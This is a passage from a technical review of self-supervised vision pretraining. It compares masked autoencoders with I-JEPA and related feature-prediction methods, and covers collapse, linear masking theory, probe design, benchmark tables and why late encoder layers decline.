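An MAE's target is fixed, whereas I-JEPA's target is the output of a network that changes during training. If the target encoder leaves out the exact pattern of leaves on a tree, the predictor is not penalized for getting it wrong. But the same freedom allows collapse, a useless solution in which both encoders produce one constant vector for every patch of every image, so the predictor can match it perfectly and the loss is zero. Pixel targets rule this out, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*. They prove that if an MAE's encoder gives every input the same output, its loss is at least the variance of the hidden pixels, because the decoder can do no better than predict the average.

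I-JEPA relies on the difference between its two branches to avoid collapse, and *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) treats this asymmetry as central to the family of methods. The asymmetry works in practice but doesn't guarantee that collapse is avoided. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, point out that a slowly moving target encoder offers no explicit control over how widely the features spread. Other methods add such control to the loss. VICReg penalises features whose variance is too small or whose dimensions duplicate one another. LeJEPA pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, and it has no second encoder.

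Latent prediction shares a problem with pixel prediction, which is that a network trained with squared error does best by predicting the average of the possibilities. Giakoumoglou and colleagues give the example of a street scene with pavement, a parked car and open sky, where the hidden part might contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. In pixels the average is a blur, and in feature space it is a vector that may describe none of the three. Their model draws a random variable from a distribution that depends on the context, so it can produce several different completions. It beat I-JEPA when both had the same architecture and training schedule.

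### Frozen features under one protocol

*PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) compares the two kinds of target by running the same probes on the final patch features of nine frozen ViT-B/16 encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

The paper introduces two of the encoders, Simple I-JEPA and PhiJEPA. Simple I-JEPA gives the encoder a random quarter of the patches and predicts the features of a 9 × 9 square of patches plus 17 scattered ones, using a single-block predictor. When the same number of targets were all scattered at random, linear-probe accuracy fell from 72.1% to 50.2%, presumably because the predictor could interpolate from nearby patches. In PhiJEPA, the context encoder receives an image with altered colours, blur or noise, and the predictor has to match the target encoder's features of a differently altered version. A small feedforward network then maps each prediction to the features of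 the clean image.

| Encoder | Learns from | Training compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Attentive probe, ImageNet (%) | Segmentation, VOC (mIoU) | Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | matching views | not counted | 78.3 | 60.4 | 30.4 |
| iBOT | matching views, hidden features | 263 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 35.6 |
| MoCo v3 | matching views | 108 | 77.7 | 68.4 | 32.1 |
| LeJEPA | matching views | 121 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 31.9 |
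| I-JEPA | hidden features | 75 | 73.7 | 61.4 | 25.4 |
| DSeq-JEPA | hidden features | about 83 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 |
| Simple I-JEPA | hidden features | 36 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 29.2 |
| PhiJEPA | hidden features | 56 | 75.6 | 69.3 | 30.7 |
| MAE | hidden pixels | 115 | 76.2 | 52.1 | 25.7 |

VOC is a segmentation benchmark with 20 object classes and a background class. iBOT adds a loss on masked patches to DINO's method, and DSeq-JEPA predicts its targets in order of their prominence in the image.

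The MAE does better here than the critics' argument would suggest. With an attentive probe, it narrowly beats all four encoders that predict only hidden features, and on ADE20K it matches I-JEPA, though it used about twice as much compute as PhiJEPA. On VOC it is last, 9 points behind I-JEPA.

However, much of the MAE's deficit on VOC seems to come from the test setup, so the score is a doubtful measure of what the pixel target teaches. Yamada and Tsai ran that test on 448 × 448 images. In a separate experiment at 224 × 224, which scored only part of each VOC image, the MAE reached 65.5 mIoU, ahead of I-JEPA (62.6) and level with Simple I-JEPA (65.0). The JEPA encoders scored about the same in both tests, and only the MAE's score changed much. It isn't clear why, but the larger images may be responsible.

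Feature prediction has a clearer advantage with simpler probes. With a linear classifier on the average patch token and 13 labelled images per class, the MAE reached 36.9% on ImageNet and I-JEPA reached 56.1%. I-JEPA also led on classifying cat and dog breeds, by 89.2% to 80.8%. The MAE led on textures, by 71.7% to 66.4%, which makes sense for a network trained to reproduce texture. Yamada and Tsai trained each of their configurations once, and the public encoders had different training lengths, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

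They also measured how much meaning each network's predictions contain. Every model saw the same 49 patches of a VOC image, and a linear classifier trained on that model's features labelled the patches the model had predicted. PhiJEPA scored 49.1 mIoU, Simple I-JEPA 44.3 and I-JEPA 32.5. For the MAE, the decoder filled in the missing pixels and the encoder then processed the completed image. This scored 20.1, well below the 35.3 from copying the features of the nearest visible patch. Going through pixels puts the MAE at a disadvantage, but anyone who wants an MAE's features for a hidden region has to do it.

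Such predictions can be useful in themselves. In a simulated task where a planner pushes a T-shaped block into place, hiding the block cut PhiJEPA's success rate from 80% to 33%. Filling in the hidden patches with the predictor's features raised it to 59%. With iBOT as the encoder, using an MAE to fill in the pixels raised the rate from 18% to 43%.

The main empirical evidence against this view is Pixio, an enlarged MAE that predicts only pixels but beats DINOv3 on depth estimation and roughly matches it on segmentation.

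### How hiding patches changes the reward

Most of the critics' evidence comes from autoencoders that are given the whole image, and masking makes a large difference. When Qi Zhang and colleagues trained an MAE on ImageNet-100 without masking, its linear-probe accuracy was 17.4%, compared with 61.2% with the usual masks. Bisulco, Balestriero (one of the critics) and colleagues explained why masking matters in the linear case in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025).

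Let $X$ hold one image per row, and let $C$ be the product of the encoder and decoder matrices, which can have rank at most $k$. The program hides each patch with probability $\rho$ by setting it to zero, and the loss is the squared error over all patches. To average over masks, note that two values from different patches are both visible with probability $(1-\rho)^2$, whereas two values from the same patch are both visible with probability $1-\rho$, which is larger by $\rho(1-\rho)$. This excess becomes a separate term:

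$$L(C) = \lVert X - (1-\rho)XC\rVert^2 + \rho(1-\rho)\lVert GC\rVert^2, \qquad G^\top G = \Sigma_p$$

Here $\Sigma = X^\top X$ is the covariance matrix up to scale, and $\Sigma_p$ is the same matrix with a zero in every entry that links two different patches. The first term is ordinary reconstruction. The second penalizes reliance on variance that stays inside single patches. The masking ratio sets the strength of this penalty, and the patch size determines which variance it applies to.

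Bisulco and colleagues prove that the best decoder spans the top $k$ eigenvectors of

$$\Sigma V^{-1}\Sigma, \qquad V = (1-\rho)\Sigma + \rho\,\Sigma_p$$

With no masking, $V = \Sigma$, so the expression reduces to $\Sigma$ and the solution is PCA. The solution is also PCA at any masking ratio if pixels correlate only within patches, because one patch then doesn't help predict another.

A toy image with three patches of one pixel each makes this concrete. Patches 1 and 2 share a signal of variance 1, and each adds its own noise of variance 0.1. Patch 3 is pure noise of variance 4. The covariance matrix is

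$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1.1&1&0\\1&1.1&0\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and the network may keep one number. The shared signal has variance 2.1 along its direction and the noise patch has 4, so PCA stores the noise. This leaves an error of 2.2, compared with 4.1 for storing the signal.

With the masked loss above, the noise patch still scores $4^2/4 = 4$ at any masking ratio, and the shared signal scores $2.1^2/(2.1-\rho)$, which is 3.27 at 75% masking. The penalty helps, but the signal would score higher than the noise patch only if the masking ratio exceeded 99.75%. This is because the loss also covers visible patches, so the network can still lower it by copying patch 3 whenever that patch is visible.

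An MAE is scored only on the hidden patches, so it benefits from encoding the shared signal but not the noise patch. When patch 3 is hidden, the other patches don't help predict it, and the network cannot reduce its error below 4. When patch 1 is hidden and patch 2 is visible, the best guess is patch 2 divided by 1.1, which cuts the error from 1.1 to 0.19. In the formula of Medina Moreira and colleagues, which counts only correlations between different patches, the shared signal contributes $\rho(1-\rho) \times 1$ and the noise patch contributes zero.

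Masking answers part of the critics' complaint by removing the reward for encoding variance confined to one patch, but it doesn't distinguish meaningful variance from meaningless variance. Suppose a fourth patch shares patch 3's variance of 4, as it might if a strongly lit wall ran across both. Predicting the wall would then reduce the loss four times as much as predicting the signal. Such backgrounds are common in photographs, so a model trained to predict pixels may still devote much of its capacity to them.

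Bisulco and colleagues also trained linear models on CIFAR-10 images and measured which input pixels affect each output pixel. Ordinary autoencoders relied on nearby pixels, while masked ones also used distant pixels, and more so with a higher masking ratio or larger patches. On artificial data with strong correlations between neighbours, the masked encoder concentrated on pixels at the edges of patches, since those best predict the adjacent patch. Filling in a patch from its border hardly requires recognising what the image shows, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that larger masks help.

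The theory has one matrix for the encoder and captures only correlations between pairs of pixels. It doesn't deal with depth at all.

### How many masks each image needs

Medina Moreira and colleagues also asked how much it matters that an MAE draws a new mask each time it sees an image. If each image keeps the same $K$ masks throughout training, the number of images per input dimension at which learning begins is approximately

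$$\alpha_c \approx \frac{\kappa_2}{\beta^2}\left(1+\frac{1-2\rho(1-\rho)}{2K\rho(1-\rho)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the signal and $\kappa_2$ the average squared variance of the noise. At 75% masking the bracket is $1 + 1.67/K$. A single mask per image therefore requires 2.67 times as many images as fresh masks do, and ten masks require 1.17 times as many. At 50% masking, a single mask costs only a factor of 2.

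This formula has a weaker basis than Medina Moreira and colleagues' theorem on masked and unmasked reconstruction. They derived it with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives accurate answers without a full proof, and the formula holds only for weak signals. Simulations agreed with their full calculations. In a small BERT, the average score on eight language tasks rose from 62.7 with one mask per text to 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks. Besides saving data, fresh masks can change what a network learns. In the linear model, a network with fresh masks learns to rely on the less noisy inputs as soon as it starts to find the signal, unlike a network with one fixed mask per image.

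One side result supports the view that pixels are the wrong thing to predict. In autoencoders without masking, further training lowered the reconstruction error but made the linear probe less accurate. Neither the theorem nor the formula has any bearing on depth.

### Images as a hierarchy of causes

A more ambitious theory describes the kind of information that masking leads a model to learn. In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume that images arise from layers of unseen variables, in which high-level variables, such as the content of a scene, generate lower-level ones and finally pixels. They prove that, under certain conditions on this process, an MAE recovers a particular set of these variables. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) restate the idea simply in *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*. The patches of an image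 depend on one another because they share information. The encoder estimates that information from the visible patches, and the decoder uses the estimate to fill in the hidden ones.

The masking ratio and the patch size determine which variables the MAE recovers. Kong and colleagues show that very small and very large ratios both lead to low-level features. When few patches are hidden, for instance, the model can fill the gaps from their neighbours. The linear theory instead predicts that features cover a wider area as the ratio rises. The two don't strictly conflict, because a feature can cover a large area and still be as simple as average brightness.

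The shared information may not amount to meaning. Shin and colleagues examined a ViT-Base MAE and found that its final patch tokens form clear groups within each image, much more so than in MoCo or a supervised ViT. They suggest that these groups are the shared information in Kong and colleagues' theory. But the groups follow colour and texture, so the theory could be right even if the recovered variables fall well short of identifying the object. The theory's hierarchy also describes how images arise, and Kong and colleagues don't match its levels to encoder blocks.

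### Masked prediction as matching views

Qi Zhang and colleagues connect the MAE to contrastive training. Suppose that two different sets of visible patches have the same hidden patches to predict. To do well on both, the network must give similar outputs for both, so it has in effect matched them. Call such a pair $x_1$ and $x_1^+$, and let $h$ be the encoder followed by the decoder. They prove that

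$$L_{\mathrm{MAE}}(h) \;\ge\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_1)^\top h(x_1^+)\big] - \varepsilon(g) + \mathrm{const}$$

A low reconstruction loss therefore forces the outputs for matched pairs to be similar. The term $\varepsilon(g)$ is the error that remains when the decoder $g$ is paired with the best possible encoder on an unmasked input, and the bound is of little use unless this error is small. The bound applies to the decoder's output, and extending it to the encoder's features requires the further assumption that the decoder never stretches or shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor.

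Another difficulty is that two real photographs almost never have exactly the same hidden pixels. If no two images do, each set of visible patches pairs only with itself, and the theorem becomes trivial. The argument seems to depend on hidden parts that are nearly the same, which the theorem as stated doesn't cover.

The theory nevertheless led Qi Zhang and colleagues to a useful experiment. Matching alone tends to squeeze features into few directions, and they give an example where reconstruction can be perfect even though all the features lie on one line. On ImageNet-100, the effective rank of an MAE's features, roughly the number of directions they use, fell during training. They therefore added a loss term that penalises similarity between the features of unrelated images. After 200 epochs on ImageNet, this raised linear-probe accuracy from 55.4% to 58.5% for a ViT-Base and from 62.2%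 to 65.8% for a ViT-Large, while fine-tuned accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points. Part of the MAE's weakness in linear probes can therefore be fixed while still predicting pixels. Their analysis covers only the encoder's final features, not those of earlier blocks.

### Late blocks without a pixel target

The late-layer decline also appears in some encoders that predict features instead of pixels. Yamada and Tsai trained a larger version of PhiJEPA, a ViT-Large, whose k-NN accuracy with ten labelled images per class was 46.9% at block 22 of 24 and 37.5% at the last block. Segmentation on VOC fell from 73.1 mIoU at block 22 to 66.0 at the end, and attentive probe accuracy fell from 78.7% to 76.3%. The ViT-Base showed hardly any difference between its last two blocks. These are preliminary results from one run, but Alkin and colleagues saw the same decline in large data2vec 2.0 models,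 which also predict features. Predicting pixels is therefore not necessary for the decline, though it may still add to it.

The weak-decoder explanation may also apply here. PhiJEPA's main predictor has a single block, so the encoder's last blocks may be doing part of the predictor's work, just as an MAE's last blocks may be doing part of the decoder's. Partial collapse is another possible cause, because the effective rank of the features fell from 321 at block 22 to 102 at the last block. A predictor with more blocks should move the best encoder block closer to the end if the first explanation is right, but should make little difference if the cause is collapse.

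## The view that simple probes miss what the model knows

A low score on frozen features may reflect a limitation of the test, whereas the explanations so far have attributed it to the features. A linear probe can fail because separating the classes requires curved boundaries, or because the useful information is in the patch tokens but not in the vector that the probe reads. He and colleagues emphasised the need for curved boundaries in 2021, but most of the later evidence supports the patch-token explanation.

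### Tuning only the last blocks

He et al. ran their partial fine-tuning test on a ViT-Large MAE. ImageNet accuracy was 73.5% with every block frozen. Training only the feedforward half of the last block raised it to 79.1%, and training the whole block raised it to 81.0%. With four or six trainable blocks, accuracy came close to the 84.9% reached with full fine-tuning.

MoCo v3 did better in the linear probe, at 77.6%, but fell behind the MAE as soon as any block became trainable, and trailed by 2.6 points with four trainable blocks. "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" uses this as its main evidence that the MAE's features are strong but not linearly separable, and concludes that linear separability shouldn't be the only measure of a representation. Its object detection results on COCO support this conclusion. Detectors built on a ViT-Large scored 53.3 with MAE pretraining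 and 49.3 with MoCo v3 pretraining. MoCo v3 was no better here than pretraining on labels.

The experiment compares the two networks fairly because both get the same trainable blocks. It is weaker evidence about what the frozen blocks contain, because the trainable blocks can learn a good deal from 1.3 million labelled images. One block of a ViT-Large has about 12.6 million weights, compared with 1 million in the linear classifier.

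The 79.1% result is easier to interpret because the feedforward half of a block handles each token separately, and the classifier in this setup reads the class token. The extra 5.6 points must therefore come from a non-linear reading of information the class token had already collected. Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, tested such a reading by putting classifiers of increasing depth on the final class token of several frozen ViT-Base networks. A three-layer classifier raised the MAE's accuracy by 1.33 points. DINO and MoCo v3 gained less than half a point from a second layer and nothing from further ones.

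A linear probe misses something in the MAE's class token, but in the ViT-Base the amount is small compared with the 10 points by which the MAE trails DINO. It isn't clear why He and colleagues found a much larger gain, though their encoder was bigger and the part they trained had 8.4 million weights that started from pretrained values.

### What the class token collects

Information about the image reaches the class token only through attention. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, measured where the class token's attention goes on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In MAEs of three sizes, the class token gives roughly 40–50% of its attention to itself. In DINO, MoCo v3 and iBOT, this share falls in the deeper blocks, so the token takes in more from the patches.

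They used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the remaining attention spreads over the patches. With 196 patches, the entropy is highest, at $\log 196 \approx 5.28$, when every patch gets equal attention. Averaged over all blocks, it is 5.03 for the MAE, 4.96 for SimMIM and 4.70 for DINO. This is as if the MAE's class token attended equally to about 153 patches and DINO's to about 110. The MAE's class token is therefore close to a plain average of the patches. Nothing in the training discourages this, since no loss acts on the token.

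To find out what information the patch tokens contain, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues replaced the class token with a weighted average of the final patch tokens, which they call selective aggregation. It is the simplest kind of attentive probe, with a single learned query. In a ViT-Base, it adds 769 trainable parameters to the classifier's 769,000. It doesn't change the tokens, so any gain must come from the weighting.

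| Encoder | Average of patches (%) | Class token (%) | Weighted patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-S | 47.1 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| MAE, ViT-H | 73.8 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| SimMIM, ViT-B | 54.3 | 51.5 | 62.8 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-H | 77.7 | no class token | 79.2 |
| CAPI, ViT-L | 76.2 | no class token | 82.4 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 71.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
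| DINO, ViT-B | 71.1 | 76.6 | 75.2 |

CAPI, which predicts features of the masked patches, also gains from the weighting, as does I-JEPA, so the benefit doesn't depend on predicting pixels. DINO and MoCo v3 gain nothing, because their training already makes the class token attend to the relevant patches.

For the MAEs, the gain over the class token shrinks as the encoder grows, from 7.0 points in the ViT-S to 1.1 in the ViT-Huge, while the late-layer decline gets worse. The decline also appears in segmentation probes, which read each patch separately without pooling. Poor pooling and the late-layer decline are therefore probably separate problems, and fixing the pooling won't remove the decline.

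Another experiment on the ViT-Base MAE shows that the weights have to favor the right patches. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues tried weights that they didn't train. The average attention of the MAE's own class token gave 67.8%, no better than the class token itself. The most concentrated of its attention heads gave 66.3%, since a head can focus on a part of the picture that has nothing to do with the label. Attention weights taken from DINO gave 70.9%, close to the 71.6% from trained weights. The MAE's patches evidently contain information about the object, but the network lacks a reliable way to find the patches that matter.

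The weighting helps most when the classes differ in small details. It raised the ViT-Base MAE's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.9% on 200 bird species and from 31.8% to 58.8% on car models.

### Attentive probes, step by step

Most attentive probes use more than one query. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* compares many designs on the same frozen encoders. The paper's own design, efficient probing, works as follows on a ViT-Base with 32 queries.

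Each query $u_j$ is a learned vector of 768 numbers, as long as a patch token. Its dot product with each of the 196 tokens gives 196 scores, and a softmax turns them into weights $a_j$. A learned matrix $W$ maps every token to a new vector of length 768, which the probe cuts into 32 pieces of 24 numbers. Query $j$ averages the $j$-th piece over all patches with its own weights:

$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u_j), \qquad y_j = W_j X a_j$$

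The probe joins the 32 results into one vector and passes it to a linear classifier. The queries have 24,576 trainable parameters, the matrix $W$ has 589,824 and the classifier has 769,000, for a total of 1.38 million.

Earlier designs also had a key matrix $K$, which maps the tokens to another space before the comparison with the query $q$. But $(KX)^\top q = X^\top (K^\top q)$, so a learned query of full length can replace $K^\top q$, and the matrix is unnecessary. In the experiments, a 12-head probe with a key matrix and a 12-query probe without one reach exactly the same accuracy.

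| Training on top of the ViT-Base MAE | Trainable parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of patches | 0.77 | 66.7 |
| Linear probe, class token | 0.77 | 67.7 |
| One query, tokens unchanged | 0.77 | 71.7 |
| 12 heads with a key matrix | 1.95 | 75.1 |
| 12 queries, no key matrix | 1.36 | 75.1 |
| 32 queries, no key matrix | 1.38 | 75.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 87 | 83.6 |

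Much heavier probes, including whole transformer blocks, add little more. Like the gain from selective aggregation, the gain from efficient probing over a linear probe shrinks as the model grows, from 17.2 points for a ViT-S MAE to 7.9 for a ViT-Base and 3.3 for a ViT-Large. DINO's ViT-Base gains half a point, so the MAE's deficit against DINO at that size falls from 9.6 points to 2.2.

Several ways of probing a ViT-Base MAE pretrained on ImageNet can be compared because the studies report almost identical linear-probe baselines of 67.7% or 67.8%. A deeper classifier on the class token adds 1.3 points. Shekhar and colleagues gave a linear probe the class tokens from all twelve blocks, which added 2.4 points. Using one set of weights over the patches adds 3.8 points, and using 32 sets adds 7.9. The groups tuned their probes differently, so the small differences mean little, but the order is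 clear enough. In this encoder, the linear probe fails mainly because it doesn't gather information from the right patches, and less because the classes need curved boundaries.

That may not hold for larger encoders. In the ViT-Large, weighting the patches adds only 1.6 points, while He and colleagues gained 5.6 by tuning a feedforward layer. The two networks had different pretraining targets and lengths, so the comparison is inconclusive.

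### Good early blocks under a poor last one

Even an attentive probe usually uses the output of only the last block. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* that this overlooks much of what pretraining provides, which is good starting weights for the lower blocks. They pretrained a very small transformer (12 blocks, 5.7 million parameters) on ImageNet by several methods, then tested each version both frozen and fine-tuned.

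| Pretraining of the small transformer | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 23.3 | 78.0 |
| SimMIM | 14.8 | 77.9 |
| DINO | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| None | – | 75.8 |

With a linear probe on frozen features, the MAE scores more than 40 points below DINO, but after fine-tuning it scores slightly higher. The decoder may partly explain the MAE's very low linear score. Gao and colleagues gave the small MAE a one-block decoder because it worked best for fine-tuning, and in He and colleagues' experiments such a decoder lowered the linear probe score by eight points.

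To find which blocks account for the benefit of pretraining, Gao and colleagues kept only the first few pretrained blocks, gave the rest random weights and fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Keeping the first few blocks of the MAE gave most of the improvement over a network without pretraining, and keeping the later ones added little. On small datasets, however, accuracy kept rising as they kept more blocks, and the later blocks mattered more as the dataset got smaller. The MAE and MoCo v3 did about equally well with only the lower blocks kept, but MoCo v3 did better when they kept the upper blocks too.

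A linear probe underestimates how useful an MAE is to someone with a million labels, but a low probe score is a fair warning to someone with a few thousand. On Pets, which has about 4,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, the fully fine-tuned MAE reached 76.5% accuracy and MoCo v3 reached 87.8%. On the much larger iNaturalist 2018, the MAE was slightly ahead, at 64.0% to 63.7%.

Gao and colleagues then improved the upper blocks during pretraining by adding a loss that makes the attention maps of the small MAE's last block match those of a ViT-Base MAE. Accuracy on Pets rose to 89.1%, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. Matching the attention maps worked better than matching the output features, which fits the evidence that an MAE's upper blocks gather information badly. However, the last block now had to both match the attention maps and support pixel reconstruction,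 and some of its attention heads behaved oddly. Connecting the decoder to block 8 instead removed the reconstruction task from the last block and raised accuracy to 90.4% on Pets and 78.7% on ImageNet. That result also supports the claim that decoding interferes with the last encoder blocks.

### What fine-tuning changes in each block

Fine-tuning changes the early blocks of an MAE very little, partly because He and colleagues' recipe multiplies the learning rate by 0.75 for each block down from the top. The first block of a ViT-Base therefore learns at about 4% of the last block's rate, and the first block of a ViT-Large at about 0.1%. This makes the small changes weak evidence that the early blocks were already good. Gao and colleagues' experiment, which kept only the first blocks, is better evidence.

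Some effects of pretraining remain in the middle blocks after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues measured how far each token's attention reaches and how many patches it covers. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the small MAE behaved much like a network trained on labels from the start, except that attention in its middle blocks stayed more local. They suggest that this preference for nearby patches is what helps on ImageNet, though they didn't test it separately.

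Fine-tuning changes the upper blocks the most. Before fine-tuning, the small MAE's attention in these blocks is unusually narrow, and afterwards it resembles that of the supervised network. In the ViT-Base, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found that the class token becomes selective, with the entropy of its attention over the patches falling to roughly the level of DINO and MoCo v3. It also attends to itself even more than before, perhaps because it no longer attends to irrelevant patches. Each patch token attends less to itself.

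Linear probing confirms that the class token learns to pool the patches itself during fine-tuning. On the fine-tuned MAE, the class token scores 80.0% and weighted patches 79.1%, whereas weighted patches scored higher before fine-tuning. Shekhar and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning moves class information into the final layer and makes the MAE more similar to DINO and MoCo v3.

### How much of the score comes from the probe

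Researchers often prefer linear probes because stronger ones can learn part of the task themselves. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), which predicts patients' diagnoses from frozen language models, keeps the probe linear so that any success can be attributed to the representation. He and colleagues train a whole block, and Przewięźlikowski and colleagues reach 74.8% on the ViT-Base MAE by adding a trainable self-attention layer. In both cases, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from information already in the features. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues left the 74.8% result out of their main comparison because it wasn't comparable to a linear probe.

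The objection is much weaker against the lighter probes. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) reports 0.769 million parameters for a linear probe on a ViT-Base and 0.770 million for a simple attention-pooling probe. *Attention, Please!* uses a probe with 48 queries and an output vector an eighth of the usual length. It has slightly more than 200,000 parameters, about a quarter as many as the linear probe, yet scores 70.3% against the linear probe's 67.7%. Parameter counts don't measure everything a probe can do, since a softmax lets it respond to each image differently, but a probe this small can't be memorising much.

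*Attention, Please!* also tests whether a probe is useful on images whose labels it never saw. It trains the 32-query probe on one dataset, freezes it, and runs k-NN on its pooled vectors for another. Without a probe, k-NN accuracy on ImageNet is 46.1%. A probe trained only on food images raises it to 58.2%, and one trained on ImageNet raises it to 70.5%. So roughly half of the improvement comes from pooling that works for images in general, or at least for more than food, and the rest depends on learning ImageNet's own classes.

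The probe also needs more training on the MAE than on other encoders, which suggests that the information in the MAE's features is harder to use, even though the final score shows that it is there. After 10 epochs, the 32-query probe on the ViT-Base MAE classified only 60.0% of images correctly, below the linear probe's final score. After 90 epochs it reached 75.6%. On the other eleven encoders in the same test, the probe reached at least 97% of its final accuracy within 10 epochs.

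Small differences between probe results may not reflect the features at all. Adding a second linear layer after the average of the patches raised the ViT-Base MAE's accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. Two linear maps in a row can only compute what a single one can, so the 1.3-point gain must come from easier training. Reporting several probes together helps. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* reports both linear and attentive probes and tries 25 training hyperparameter settings for each. This adds little computation because all the probes share one pass through the frozen encoder.

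Using k-NN instead of a trained probe also affects how models compare. k-NN scores 21.6 points below the linear probe on MAE's ViT-Base, but only 1.2 points below it on DINO's. A trained classifier can ignore irrelevant directions that distort k-NN distances, such as those encoding patch position. When *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* removes positional noise from the features of masked models, linear-probe scores barely change.

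With few labels, better pooling helps the MAE but doesn't make it competitive. The 32-query probe on the ViT-Base reaches 60.9% with 5% of ImageNet's labels and 65.2% with 10%. With 1%, selective aggregation raises the same encoder from 39.1% to 48.3%. BEiT v2, a masked model of the same size that predicts more abstract targets than pixels, reaches 69.0% in that test. Both models use weighted patches, so the 20-point difference must come from the patch tokens themselves, not from a badly pooled class token.

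## Where the best layer lies

The choice of probe changes an encoder's score and may also change which block scores best. Skean and colleagues found that an MAE's accuracy rises up to its last block, while Alkin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found that it peaks earlier. All three groups tested a ViT-Large MAE, so their findings conflict quite directly.

| Study | Encoder | Pretraining images | Source of the image vector | Test | Test images | Best block |
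|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | ViT-L | ImageNet | learned weights over patches | trained classifier | ImageNet, 1,000 or 100 classes | 24 of 24 |
| Alkin and colleagues | ViT-B, ViT-L, ViT-H | ImageNet | class token | k-NN, tuned number of neighbours | ImageNet | before the last, with a larger fall in larger encoders |
| Yang and colleagues | ViT-L | ImageNet | class token | k-NN, ten neighbours | ImageNet | 21 of 24 |
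| Yang and colleagues | ViT-H | ImageNet | class token | k-NN, ten neighbours | ImageNet | 24 of 32 |

The ViT-Large encoders match in size and pretraining data, so neither can explain the conflict. The test images also match, unless Skean and colleagues used only 100 classes, which seems unlikely to move a peak by several blocks. The remaining possible explanations are the pooling and the classifier. An attentive probe learns both, whereas the two k-NN studies use the class token and train nothing.

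The k-NN test seems to exaggerate the problem. In Alkin and colleagues' results for the last block, k-NN accuracy falls from 60.6% for the ViT-Large to 58.1% for the ViT-Huge, but linear-probe accuracy rises from 77.5% to 78.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to k-NN because the linear probe could also read the last four blocks together. When Alkin and colleagues gave k-NN the joined class tokens of those blocks, its accuracy rose by 2.7 points for the ViT-Large and 3.3 for the ViT-Huge. The same change moved accuracy by less than a point for iBOT and Mugs, two ViT-Large encoders trained by matching views. So the blocks just below the top of an MAE contain class information that the top block's class token lacks, or at least arranges badly.

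Pooling doesn't fully explain the decline, which also appears in Yang and colleagues' segmentation probe, where nothing is pooled. Most plausibly, a ViT-Large MAE has a mild late-layer decline that an attentive probe can hide. Skean and colleagues didn't test a ViT-Huge, where the decline is about twice as large when measured by k-NN.

### Distribution shift as a cause

Late layers may also be weak because of distribution shift, a difference between a network's training and test images. Skean and colleagues couldn't detect this effect with their ImageNet tests, so Ambroise Odonnat and colleagues tested networks on less familiar images in *Layer by layer, module by module*, a March 2026 workshop paper.

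One study trained a linear probe on the class token after each of the 12 blocks of a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels. The 11 test datasets included flowers, pets, drawings, small photographs and blurred or noisy versions of those photographs. The study then fine-tuned the network on each dataset and repeated the probes.

Before fine-tuning, the late blocks did well on flowers but got worse as the datasets became harder, and on noisy photographs the best block was well before the last. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose up to the last block on every dataset. Odonnat and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is the primary cause of the late blocks' decline.

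The experiment supports a weaker claim. Fine-tuning removes the shift, but it also trains the last block directly on the labels the probe must predict. Either change could make the curve rise, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Odonnat and colleagues also had no direct measure of shift, so they ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, which depends on both how hard a dataset is and how unfamiliar its images are.

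Their later study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, includes a cleaner test, in which the classes and the frozen network stayed the same. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast, at three levels of severity. As severity increased, the best probing point moved to earlier blocks, and its advantage over the last block's output grew. This shift between the probe's training and test images isn't quite the same as a shift between pretraining and later use, but the result is good evidence that late features are more fragile.

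### Eight places in every block

Odonnat and colleagues' November 2026 study is by far the largest on where to probe. They trained more than 144,000 linear probes, almost 90,000 of them on 15 vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. The vision models are supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, and none is an MAE.

Odonnat and colleagues probed eight successive points in the block: the outputs of the first normalisation and of attention; the sum $z'$ after the first residual connection; the output of the second normalisation; the outputs of the feedforward network's first linear map, activation function and second linear map; and the sum $z''$, which is the block's output. At each point they trained a linear probe on the average of the patch tokens, excluding the class token.

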